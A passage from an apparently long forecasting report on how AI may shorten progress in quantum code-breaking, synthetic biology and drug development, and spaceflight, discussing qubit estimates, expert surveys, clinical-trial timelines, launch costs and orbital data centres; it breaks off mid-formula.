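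In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated that factoring a 2048-bit RSA integer would take 20 million physical qubits. Six years later, Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million with the same assumptions about hardware. He used approximate arithmetic that needs far fewer logical qubits, stored each idle logical qubit in 430 physical qubits instead of 1,352, and shrank the part of the machine that prepares special states for the hardest operations.

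Theory alone therefore cut the number of qubits required about 20-fold. If the largest machines doubled in size every two years, this reduction would bring the code-breaking date forward by almost nine years. But Gidney's machine would take about five days instead of eight hours, so the total work, measured as qubits multiplied by running time, fell by only about a third.

Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits tenfold again without changing his assumptions about hardware. Three teams changed those assumptions in 2026. Webster and colleagues allow connections between distant qubits, which makes denser codes possible. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses atoms that lasers can move around. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) uses superconducting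 "cat" qubits, which strongly suppress one of the two main kinds of error.

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Qubit-days | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 million | Square grid, 0.1% errors |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | 5 days | 4.5 million | The same |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | 3 million | 0.1% errors, longer connections |
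| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 102,000 | 97 days | 9.9 million | Movable atoms, cycles 1,000 times slower |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3 days | 71,000 | Cat qubits with almost no bit-flips |

Cain and colleagues could manage with as few as 11,000 atoms, but the calculation would probably take years.

A design with fewer qubits may be harder to build. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), a Google paper, argues that chips with the long connections in Webster and colleagues' design could be harder to make accurately than larger, simpler chips. The difficulty is real, although Google builds the simpler kind and so has an interest in this conclusion.

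The cat-qubit estimate optimistically assumes that a qubit suffers a bit-flip (one of the two kinds of error) only about once in 100 years. The longest time between bit-flips that Alice & Bob, the company behind the estimate, has measured is 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. If bit-flips happened about once an hour, the machine would need roughly 45,000 qubits instead. That would still be a very low estimate, provided that the qubits kept their quality in a machine thousands of times larger than a single test device.

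### Expert forecasts and official deadlines

For the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts when a quantum computer would be able to break RSA-2048 in 24 hours. The average probability was 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within fifteen. These are ranges because the experts chose broad bands of probability, and Mosca and Piani averaged the low ends and the high ends separately. The report, published by the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, is dated March 2026, so the periods end in about 2036 and 2041.

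The forecasts have moved quickly. The optimistic ten-year average was 34% a year earlier. But PostQuantum's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), a review of the survey, notes that one of the survey's answer bands runs from 30% to 70%, so two or three experts changing their answers can shift the average noticeably. The number of respondents has also fallen from 37 to 26 in two years, and none is based in China.

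The experts answered before the 2026 estimates came out, which suggests that their forecasts may now be too cautious. But none of the smaller machines in the table would meet the 24-hour limit, which is a reason to doubt that. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that their design could finish in 75 minutes, but only with about 611,000 qubits.

Governments want to replace vulnerable encryption before anyone can break it, partly because spies can collect messages now and decrypt them later. A draft from the American standards agency NIST would discourage the use of vulnerable systems after 2030 and forbid it after 2035. Gidney supports those dates, though he does not expect a quantum computer large enough to break the encryption by 2030. The European Union wants operators of critical infrastructure to switch by the end of 2030, and Canada wants its government's high-priority systems switched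 by the end of 2031.

Replacing the encryption could take longer than these plans allow. In October 2026, US government auditors reported that none of the 24 major federal agencies they reviewed was fully prepared, according to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*.

### What AI has already shortened

AI has had its clearest success in designing circuits, the sequences of operations that a quantum computer carries out. In November 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues used large language models to redesign Gidney's code-breaking circuit (*Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*). Their best circuits need up to 78.6% fewer Toffoli gates than Gidney's at the same precision. These gates are three-qubit operations that take up much of the running time.

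Previous AI searches had mostly improved small pieces of a circuit. Li and colleagues had the AI reorganise all four stages of the calculation together. The largest saving came from looking up a set of numbers once for up to 24 parts of the calculation instead of once for each. Random tests would miss errors that occur about once in ten billion cases, so the researchers worked out a mathematical limit on how often those errors could happen.

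The first new circuit with fewer than a billion gates needs 2,433 logical qubits, compared with about 1,400 in Gidney's main design. If running time fell in proportion to the number of gates, an attack would take about 18 hours instead of Gidney's five days, but his machine would need at least 1.3 million physical qubits instead of 0.9 million. So the AI redesign would make an attack much faster without making the machine easier to build.

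A team from Harvard, Anthropic and the quantum company QuEra reports even larger gains on smaller problems. In eight tasks, language models reduced the combined use of qubits and running time by factors ranging from four to more than 9,100, according to Lupa.cz's *Anthropic navrhuje kvantové obvody, rekordní opravy kvantových chyb, korekce v reálném čase*. In one task, the number of qubits fell from about 190,000 to under 2,400. Gains of that size suggest that nobody had worked hard on some of the original designs. Li and colleagues' smaller improvement is more impressive because experts had been refining the RSA circuit for decades.

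Circuit design suits AI because an ordinary computer can test many candidate circuits quickly. AI can also help check the theory. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes how AI agents translated the attack on RSA-2048 into Lean, a proof-checking language.

AI could also improve decoding and calibration, the regular retuning of the signals that control each qubit. The error rate is a clear measure of success for both, and improving either could raise Λ, which would reduce the number of physical qubits needed. Quantinuum uses AI decoders on Helios, but its announcement gives no figure for their contribution. Asianet Newsable's *INFQ Stock Surges After Infleqtion Solves Key Technical Hurdle* (2026) reports Infleqtion's claim that an AI-assisted discovery halved the number of physical gates in one important logical operation. That should reduce errors too, though the company has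 an interest in publicising the result.

### What AI has not shortened

Making chips, cooling them and obtaining parts such as lasers still take about as long as before. By Amdahl's law, instant circuit design would do little to shorten a project that spends most of its time on these steps. IonQ's Stage C work for DARPA, for example, runs through 2029 and covers several generations of hardware, each of which the company has to build and test.

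The remaining problems differ between types of machine. Bill Coish of McGill University, one of the experts in the survey, lists lost photons in machines that use light, poor links between superconducting chips and slow operations in neutral-atom machines. He considers these engineering problems and expects someone to break RSA within 15 to 20 years.

Neutral atoms show how much engineering remains. Researchers have trapped 6,100 of them in one array but did not use the array for computation. Accurate operations between atoms have worked only in regions of a few hundred atoms, partly because they require intense laser light. Cain and colleagues think using the lasers more efficiently could raise this number a thousandfold, but engineers still have to combine these advances in a single machine.

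Going from Willow's 105 qubits to Gidney's 900,000 takes about 13 doublings. To get there by the end of 2036, a company would have to double the size of its machine about every nine months without losing accuracy. Going from Quantinuum's present 98 qubits to its target of 30,000 by the same date takes just over eight doublings, or one about every 15 months. IBM's target of 100,000 by 2033 implies a doubling about every 18 months from Condor. A better algorithm or code that halves the number of qubits required saves one doubling, so AI could bring the date forward by years by finding such improvements, even if manufacturing got no faster.

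### Useful applications by 2031, 2036 and 2041

The most plausible use of quantum computers by 2031 is scientific research on machines with about 100 logical qubits. IBM and Quantinuum could each be two years late and still have a fault-tolerant computer by then. Thomas Wong of Creighton University says known useful applications need at least about 100 logical qubits. Microsoft suggested in 2024 that 100 would bring scientific benefits, but that commercial benefits would need closer to 1,000. Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech calls Quantinuum's result impressive but still has doubts about whether errors will stay as rare in more complex operations.

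IBM says it has already done a 70-qubit calculation that is impractical on ordinary computers. The calculation took about 15 minutes, but the researchers chose it because it is hard to simulate, not because anyone needed the answer.

By 2036 quantum computers could plausibly help researchers study materials. One candidate for study is the Fermi–Hubbard model, which describes how electrons move and interact in a solid. Webster and colleagues estimate that a machine with 58,000 physical qubits could calculate the lowest energy of a 16-by-16 version in minutes, while an earlier estimate required 940,000 qubits. If physical errors were ten times rarer, 20,000 qubits would be enough. The 2036 date is consistent with DARPA's forecast of a worthwhile machine by 2033 and allows three more years.

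Code-breaking by 2036 is less likely, but still a serious possibility. The experts' average estimate in the survey is below 50% even when their answers are read optimistically, and seven of the 26 put the chance at 5% or less. A machine could also meet DARPA's criteria and still be much too small to break RSA-2048.

The survey suggests that code-breaking by 2041 is more likely than not, although eight of the 26 experts put the chance below 50%. Chemists could also use a machine of that size to study molecules such as FeMoco, the cluster of atoms that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into a form plants can absorb. An accurate calculation might suggest a better catalyst for making fertiliser, but chemists would still have to make and test it. Ordinary computers running AI will also be getting better at these problems, so the quantum computer will have to outperform the AI methods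 available by then rather than those of 2026.

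## Synthetic biology: fast design, slow tests

AI now helps synthetic biologists design proteins and DNA much faster, but they still have to build each design from chemicals and test it in living cells or organisms. In October 2024, Dario Amodei made the most ambitious forecast for the field in *Machines of Loving Grace*, predicting that AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. Whether he is right depends largely on how much of the slow building and testing AI can help scientists avoid.

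### The design, build, test and learn cycle

Suppose a researcher wants a protein that binds to cancer cells. In the design stage, the researcher picks a shape and finds a chain of amino acids that should fold into it. To build the protein, the researcher orders DNA that encodes the chain and puts it into cells, which make the protein. To test it, the researcher purifies the protein and measures whether it binds. The researcher learns from the results, including the failures, and chooses the next designs.

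Building is slow partly because cells take time to multiply. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, McCarty writes that copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells takes up to a week. *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, divides about every 20 minutes at best, while human cells divide about once a day. Growing one cell into a billion takes about 30 rounds of division, or ten hours for *E. coli* and a month for human cells. A salt-marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes would need less than five hours.

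AI has sped up design the most, and it also helps with learning. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) reports that the two organisations are using AI agents to analyse and annotate data and to coordinate projects. Testing is harder to automate. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining one of its experiments. To find the cause, a robot would have had to notice an oily film in the dish.

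Tests are also hard to skip because biologists cannot yet predict the answers to simple questions. If they move a plant gene into *E. coli*, they don't know whether the bacterium will make a working protein until they try it.

### Designs that work in the laboratory

AI designs now work in the laboratory often enough to change how biologists work. *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (Pacesa et al., 2025) describes proteins designed to bind to a range of targets, including common allergens. Between 10% and 100% of the designs worked, depending on the target.

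Antibodies have been harder to design. The company Chai Discovery (2025) reported in *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* that 16% of its designs bound to their targets. It tested up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets and went from design to laboratory result in under two weeks. If every design had a 16% chance of binding, a set of 20 would include at least one binder 97% of the time. Chai found a binder for only half of the targets, so some targets must be much harder than the average suggests.

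Whole genomes have a lower success rate. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King and colleagues (2025) used AI to write genomes for a virus that infects only bacteria. About 300 designs yielded 16 working viruses, or roughly 5%. The natural virus they started from has 11 genes, while *E. coli* has about 4,400, including hundreds whose function biologists do not know.

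A laboratory that can find a good protein among twenty candidates needs fewer rounds of the cycle than one that must search thousands. But a medicine also has to reach the right tissue, last long enough and do little harm, and AI is much worse at predicting these than at predicting whether a protein will bind to its target.

### The cost of reading and writing DNA

The cost of reading DNA has fallen very quickly. McCarty writes that the cost of reading a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021, so it halved about every 14 months. Ultima Genomics, which makes sequencing machines, advertised an $80 genome in 2025, though that price may leave out costs that the earlier figures include.

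Writing DNA has not kept up. The price fell from about $20 a letter in 2000 to about $0.10 in late 2024, but it has been flat or rising since 2020. At $0.10 a letter, writing the 3.2 billion letters of a human genome would cost $320 million, not including the cost of joining the pieces together.

This gap affects how useful AI can be. Reading DNA is cheap, so AI models have plenty of natural sequences to learn from, but somebody has to write a new sequence to find out what it does. Writing a human gene costs several hundred dollars. At $300 each, 20 designs would cost $6,000 to write, and 10,000 would cost $3 million. McCarty thinks another hundredfold fall in the price of writing DNA would be one of the best ways to speed up experiments.

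### What AI did for beginners at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI helps with hands-on work. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that included growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025.

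The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three of those tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rates they saw, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

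Some of the other results favoured AI. About 69% of the people with AI grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of those without it, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows more clearly than text how to hold a pipette.

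These results cannot show how the models of 2026 would perform. Newer models may choose a wrong sequence less often, because that is an error of reasoning, but better written instructions would probably do less to improve manual skill. The trial is also a poor guide to how much AI helps trained biologists, who are more likely to spot a wrong answer. Evidence of this kind will usually be out of date when it is published. This trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out six months later.

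### Why Amodei chose a factor near ten

Amodei counts time from the arrival of "powerful AI", meaning something like a country of geniuses in a data centre. He imagines AI doing the whole job of a biologist, including choosing experiments and directing robots or human assistants to run them. He says critics who think of AI as a tool for analysing data miss most of the possible speed-up.

He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries account for more than half of all progress in biology. One example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

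Amodei gives several reasons. The same few people often make many of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize how they could use it. And most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

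This evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers who make several discoveries may also have more money, better equipment and better students. In 1990, CRISPR was one of many bacterial oddities, most of which led nowhere, and it looks like an obvious opportunity only in hindsight. The rest of biology also might not speed up. If major discoveries produced half of all progress and came ten times as often, while the other half continued at its old pace, biology would move 5.5 times as fast. Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, near the bottom of Amodei's range.

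Amodei doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments and new equipment take time and need several rounds. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is 100 to 200 times the usual pace. His doubt is therefore mainly about how soon the first results could arrive. Progress could be much faster after that if enough projects ran in parallel.

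He concedes other limits too. Cell cultures can take weeks, animal experiments months and human studies years or decades. Biological data are often noisy, and living systems are so complicated that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one part. Scientists might double the human lifespan within the decade without being able to confirm it, because the people in the study would still be alive.

In February 2026 Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that his country of geniuses would probably arrive within one to three years and had a 90% chance of arriving within ten. If it arrived at the end of 2028, the 5 to 10 years in his biology forecast would end between 2033 and 2038. He was less certain about work whose results are hard to check, such as a discovery like CRISPR, and his biology forecast relies on discoveries of that kind.

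### A drug that takes twelve years

Suppose a drug needs four years of discovery, seven years of clinical trials and one year of regulatory review. These figures are realistic. OpenAI puts the average length of clinical trials at nearly 7.5 years, and Singh (2026) writes in *AI in drug discovery* that getting from a biological target to a candidate drug traditionally takes three to four years.

| Case | Discovery | Trials and review | Total | Speed-up |
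|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | 1 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.4 years | 8 years | 8.4 years | 1.4 |
| Trials also take half as long | 0.4 years | 4.5 years | 4.9 years | 2.4 |
| Trials and review take one year in all | 0.4 years | 1 year | 1.4 years | 8.6 |

Instant discovery would raise the speed-up only to 1.5. Amodei's forecast depends on something close to the last row, and he assumes that a drug could get through the process in about a year.

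AI could also raise the share of drugs that succeed. About 10% of drugs that enter trials now reach approval. If AI tripled that to 30%, a hundred drugs entering trials would lead to 30 approvals instead of ten, but each drug would still take 8.4 years.

If trials and review keep taking eight years, a drug approved by the end of 2031 must have entered trials by the end of 2023, and a drug approved by the end of 2041, when this forecast ends, must enter trials by the end of 2033. AI that became powerful in 2034 could increase the number of drugs approved by then only by improving or speeding up trials and review.

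### AI-designed drugs in trials

AI has already shortened discovery, though by much less than a factor of ten. Singh describes a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs, as the first to complete a mid-stage trial with both its target and its molecule designed by AI. Getting from target to candidate took 18 months, which would cut roughly two years from the twelve years in the example. Lung capacity improved more in patients on higher doses, but the trial had only 71 patients.

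Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is further along. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that it completely cleared the skin of over 35% of patients within 16 weeks, more than 2.5 times the rate for a rival pill. In September 2026 Takeda, which owns the drug, announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had accepted its application for review and would decide in the first quarter of 2027. Drugs described as "designed with AI" can differ widely in how much of the work AI did.

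Even this successful drug has taken years. Takeda bought it in 2022, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*, so the FDA's decision will come at least four years later. Each patient's main result is measured after only 16 weeks, but Takeda had to recruit nearly 3,000 patients, follow some of them for a year and prepare applications.

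Drugs from AI-focused companies show early signs of a higher success rate. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45% of them advance from Phase II, the mid-stage trials, compared with 29% across the industry. If success at the other stages stayed the same, the overall rate would rise from 10% to about 15.5%, well short of the tripling in the example.

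The 45% figure is based on limited data. If it came from nine successes among 20 drugs, for instance, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 66%. AI companies may also have chosen easier diseases.

Investors are betting on much better results. BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight* reports that Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, has raised at least $7.7 billion without putting a drug into trials.

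### Whether better drugs would have shorter trials

Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A small benefit is hard to distinguish from chance, so researchers need many patients to detect it. Covid-19 vaccines based on mRNA worked very well and were approved in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough.

The statistics support him up to a point. Suppose a trial divides patients into two equal groups and counts events such as bone fractures. By the usual standards of evidence, the number of events it needs is roughly

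*D* ≈ 31 / (ln *h*)²

where *h* is the rate of fractures with the drug divided by the rate without it. If a drug prevents a fifth of fractures (*h* = 0.8), the trial needs about 630 of them. If it prevents half, about 65 are enough. With the same number of patients, the trial of the better drug would take about an eighth of the time.

Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that a drug likely to succeed can still be slow to test. Her example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Experiments on rats predict the effects of osteoporosis drugs unusually well, and 83.7% of late-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% for all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. Fractures are so infrequent that a trial typically has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 patients for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion.

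The osteoporosis example shows that confidence in a drug does not by itself shorten its trial, but it is a weaker objection to Amodei's claim, which is about drugs with much larger benefits. Even those drugs can have side effects that take years to appear, and a treatment for ageing might need decades of follow-up. Teslo also says Amodei suggested that trials will take one year. In the published transcript, Patel raises that figure, but Amodei assumes much the same in his essay, so Teslo's criticism still applies to him.

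Measuring a drug's effect earlier in trials could save more time than designing better drugs. In osteoporosis trials, for example, researchers could measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures. Teslo writes that it took 12 years to qualify bone density for this use, mainly because companies held the data separately and had little reason to pay for a measure that their rivals could also use. AI can help find such measures, but companies would still have to agree to share their data.

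Regulators have begun to ask for less evidence. In February 2026 the FDA said it would normally require one good trial of a new drug. BioWorld's *Changing US FDA trial default a global matter* warns that the FDA may be expecting too much from the change, because regulators abroad and insurers have their own requirements. The FDA can still be strict. BioSpace reports that it rejected the lung cancer drug ivonescimab in November because the trial had not shown an improvement in overall survival.

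Amodei now worries that AI will produce drugs faster than regulators can process them. If an agency could review 50 drugs a year and received 150, it would have 300 waiting after three years, or six years of work. He wants a simpler process for drugs that are clearly safe and effective. He also expects delivery to take time after approval, especially in poor countries, and gives the example of polio, which health workers are still trying to eradicate decades after the vaccine appeared.

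### Misuse and regulation

Some of the knowledge that helps biologists make medicines could also help someone cause deliberate harm. Amodei wants faster drug approval but stricter rules on dangerous uses of AI. He told Patel that if the evidence of a bioterrorism risk became strong enough, the law should require AI companies to use classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. He thought this could happen before the end of 2026.

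In the trial with novices, the models gave no clear advantage on the main outcome, even with no safety classifiers switched on. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, so the trial does not settle how urgent such rules are.

Safety rules could slow legitimate research, depending on how governments write them. A filter that wrongly blocks a vaccine researcher's question might delay the work by an afternoon, while a serious incident could lead governments to halt whole lines of research. Small delays will also matter more as design gets faster. If a security check added a week to every DNA order, a team that spent six months on each design would hardly notice, but a team that went from design to result in two weeks would now need three.

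## Space: launch costs, hardware cycles and automated industry

A new rocket, like a new drug, has to pass real-world tests, and a failed test can destroy hardware that took months to build. AI will therefore probably speed up spaceflight less than mathematics or software. Spaceflight could still change a great deal by 2041 if reaching orbit becomes much cheaper, or if robots start building rockets and the factories that make them.

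### Launches and prices in late 2026

Growth in launches has paused. The world made 279 orbital launches by the end of November 2026, four fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to a Russian tally, *Россия провела три космических запуска в ноябре, США — 12, Китай — 11* (2026). Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* shows that the mass of satellites and other payloads launched rose by 26% in 2025 to 3,194 tonnes. By 28 September 2026 it had reached 2,121 tonnes, about 11% behind the average pace of 2025. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* puts the 2025 mass about 15% lower.

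The pause mostly reflects SpaceX's plans. The company flew its Falcon 9 rocket 165 times in 2025 but only 125 times in 2026 up to early December, according to Wall's *A vision of the future* (2026). Of those 125 flights, 85 carried satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's internet network. The company is moving Starlink launches to its much larger rocket, Starship, which is not yet flying often enough to make up the difference.

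SpaceX has listed a Falcon 9 launch at about $70 million in recent years. With a full load of about 17 tonnes, that is roughly $4,000 per kilogram to low Earth orbit. Starship could be far cheaper because SpaceX designed both stages to be reused, whereas Falcon 9 loses its upper stage on every flight.

Starship first reached orbit in September 2026. On its next flight, in November, it released 26 satellites and circled the Earth 14 times before the launch tower's mechanical arms caught the upper stage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX’s Starship, after mishap, returns from orbit and is captured by launchpad* (2026). The booster exploded over the Gulf of Mexico after a low-fuel alarm cut short its return. SpaceX has now recovered each stage, but never both from the same flight. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery* notes that routine reuse also depends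 on inspections, refurbishment and repeat launches, which a single catch cannot demonstrate.

Other satellite operators may not get lower prices as SpaceX's costs fall, and for some years they could find it harder to reach orbit. SpaceX has reportedly stopped booking new commercial launches on Falcon rockets (Dreier, 2026, *Starship's triumph and Vulcan's failure*). Starship's dispenser fits only Starlink satellites, and the American rockets that might replace Falcon 9 have either failed recently or fallen behind schedule.

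### Moon landings and missed dates

NASA plans to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028 on Artemis IV. In an October update, NASA (2026) said that Artemis III would first test docking with the landers in Earth orbit in 2027. A year earlier, *SpaceX launches Starship megarocket on successful test flight* (Cardenas and Donaldson, 2025) reported that Artemis III was due to land astronauts in mid-2027, but that a safety panel had warned it could be "years late". China aims to land its first crew by 2030.

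In November 2021, NASA said astronauts would land on the Moon no earlier than 2025. Five years later, the landing is still about two years away, so the programme has made roughly two years of planned progress in five. At that rate, astronauts would land at the end of 2031. This is a crude extrapolation from one programme, and some of the hard work is done, since four astronauts flew around the Moon in April 2026. But SpaceX's landing plan requires Starship to refuel in orbit with super-cold propellant, which it has never done.

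Company forecasts from ten years ago were further off. In June 2016 Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, said the company should be able to launch people to Mars in 2024. In 2026 he shifted the company's focus away from Mars, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He now wants more than 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030. Starship flew four times in 2026, so the annual number of flights would have to double about every four months to reach that target. Falcon 9 took fifteen years to reach 165 launches a year.

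### How far the experience curve can take launch costs

If launch costs fall by 20% with each doubling of cumulative launches, cutting them to a tenth of today's level would take about 10.3 doublings, bringing the total to roughly 1,300 times the current number. Jonathan's Space Pages lists 7,390 orbital launch attempts up to late September 2026, so the total would have to exceed nine million. At the record 2025 pace of 329 launches a year, costs would be only about 15% lower by the end of 2041.

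The 20% rate is an assumption borrowed from solar panels. Rockets have no equally well-established learning rate, because their makers seldom publish costs and prices also reflect subsidies and competition. A tenfold fall in cost would take about 88 times the launches to date at a 30% rate, and nearly four million times at 10%.

A new design can cut costs faster than the experience curve predicts if it removes a whole expense, such as building a new rocket for every flight. For example, a reusable rocket might cost $90 million to build and $10 million per flight to fuel, refurbish and operate. If it flies once, the flight costs $100 million. The average falls to $19 million per flight over ten flights and $10.9 million over a hundred. Most of the saving comes within the first ten flights, and reuse alone can't bring the cost below $10 million. Further savings have to come from cheaper refurbishment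 and operations, where the slower gains from experience matter again.

A new design also restarts the count. Starship has flown only 15 times, so its first few doublings in total flights will come quickly. American regulators have reviewed the environmental effects of up to 44 launches a year in Florida and are studying up to 100 a year in Texas, according to Tesla Mag's *Starship vol 16* (2026). If SpaceX flew the combined maximum of 144 times a year from now until the end of 2041, total flights would double about seven times, and at a 20% learning rate the cost per flight would fall fivefold. But the early flights were tests, and if the count started at the hundredth flight, the cost would fall less than threefold from there.

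SpaceX would also need enough cargo to fill these flights. At 100 tonnes per flight, 144 flights would carry 14,400 tonnes a year, four and a half times what the world launched in 2025. Starship's development costs make high demand even more important. Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) reports that SpaceX spent $3 billion developing the rocket in 2025. If it spent that much every year, recovering the money from 14,400 tonnes of cargo would add about $210 to the price per kilogram.

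### Clocks that AI cannot change

Spacecraft usually leave for Mars when Earth and Mars are positioned for a journey that uses little propellant. Earth goes round the Sun in one year and Mars in 1.88, so these positions repeat every 1/(1 − 1/1.88) years, or about 26 months. Fifteen years contain about seven of these launch windows. A powerful enough rocket could leave at other times, but it would need much more propellant.

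Seven windows allow seven rounds of learning from robotic landings, because the journey takes six to nine months and leaves engineers well over a year to study the result before the next window. A crewed round trip takes about two and a half years if the crew waits on Mars for an efficient route home, so its lessons could not be used until the second window after it left. Even if the first crew left in the next window, around the end of 2028, only three such trips, each building on the last, could finish by the end of 2041. SpaceX could send a hundred ships in one window, but it would still have to wait as long to find out whether people could live on Mars and return.

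Test flights near Earth can happen more often, but only when the hardware is ready. The shortest gap between two Starship flights is 37 days, according to Xataka's *Una red de control aéreo, un aviso a navegantes y unas restricciones*. In early December 2026, neither stage expected to fly next had completed its ground engine test. An AI system could work out overnight why the last booster ran low on fuel, but engineers would still need a booster to test the repair.

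### Where AI already helps

AI can speed up the design of individual parts. In 2023 NASA engineers described using AI to design brackets and supports for scientific instruments. The software could produce a design in an hour or two, and some parts weighed up to two-thirds less than human-designed ones. At a launch price of $4,000 per kilogram, removing 10 kg from a satellite saves $40,000. The engineers still had to make and test the parts, and brackets account for only a small share of a mission's schedule.

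Autonomy can save more time far from Earth. A radio signal can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover there in real time. In December 2025 NASA's Perseverance rover completed two drives, a few hundred metres in all, along routes planned by a generative AI model. Such automation lets a small team operate more spacecraft and gather more data from each one, but it does not make the next landing happen sooner.

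Better management can also shorten schedules. NASA says it cut processing times for Artemis III hardware by about half, and redesigned, built and tested a fuel-line component in five months at about a tenth of a supplier's estimate. It credits its own engineers and doesn't mention AI. These gains suggest that a good part of the old schedule was avoidable, and AI might help find more avoidable delays.

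### Data centres in orbit

Data centres in orbit could provide the demand that cheap launches require. SpaceX plans a network called Starmind, which Musk says will contain a million satellites running AI. About 60 of the latest Starlink satellites fit on a Starship. If Starmind's satellites were the same size, SpaceX would need about 16,700 launches to put them all in orbit. If each lasted five years, replacing them would take about 3,300 launches a year.

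The main attraction of computing in orbit is solar power. In a suitable orbit, a panel is in sunlight almost all the time, and a company does not have to wait for land or a grid connection. But it has to pay to launch every kilogram. On the ground, one kilowatt of continuous power costs about $3,500 over five years at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. If a satellite weighs 10 kg for each kilowatt its chips use, the launch price must be below $350 per kilogram for the launch to cost less than the electricity it replaces. If the satellite weighs twice as much, the threshold falls to $175.

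Google plans to test its own AI chips in orbit. In November 2025, its researchers estimated a similar threshold, with orbital data centres becoming competitive at about $200 per kilogram, and thought launch prices could fall that far by the mid-2030s. That would be a 20-fold fall from $4,000. At a 20% learning rate, it would require the total number of rockets ever launched to double more than 13 times. The estimate is therefore plausible only if Starship or a similar rocket lowers prices faster than the historical learning curve implies.

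Electricity is also a small part of the cost of AI. If chips that draw one kilowatt cost $30,000, free electricity would save about 12% of that over five years. Broken chips are hard to replace in orbit, so losing an extra tenth of them to radiation and other faults would cancel most of the saving. The stronger argument for computing in orbit is that power on the ground may become hard to get at any reasonable price.

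Cooling is another difficulty, because space has no air or water to carry heat away and a satellite has to radiate it. A radiator at about 57°C gives off roughly 1.2 kilowatts per square metre if both sides face cold space. A one-gigawatt data centre would therefore need close to a square kilometre of radiators, as well as about three square kilometres of solar panels. Engineers could divide this area among many satellites, but the satellites would then have to exchange data quickly enough to work together. All of this is physically possible, but it adds weight, so launch prices would have to fall further for the idea to pay.

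Demand from these data centres could also crowd out other uses of space. To Dreier, SpaceX seems more interested in launching its own data centres than in selling Starship's capacity. Launches could then increase enormously while NASA's science missions waited longer for a rocket.

### Robots that build robots

An industrial explosion, in which factories build robots that build more factories, could speed up space activity much more than better designs or cheaper fuel. The number of available workers limits industry today, because another factory produces little without people to run it. That limit would disappear if AI and robots could do all the work.

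A simple model shows what the pace depends on:

*g* = *s* · *Y*/*K* − δ

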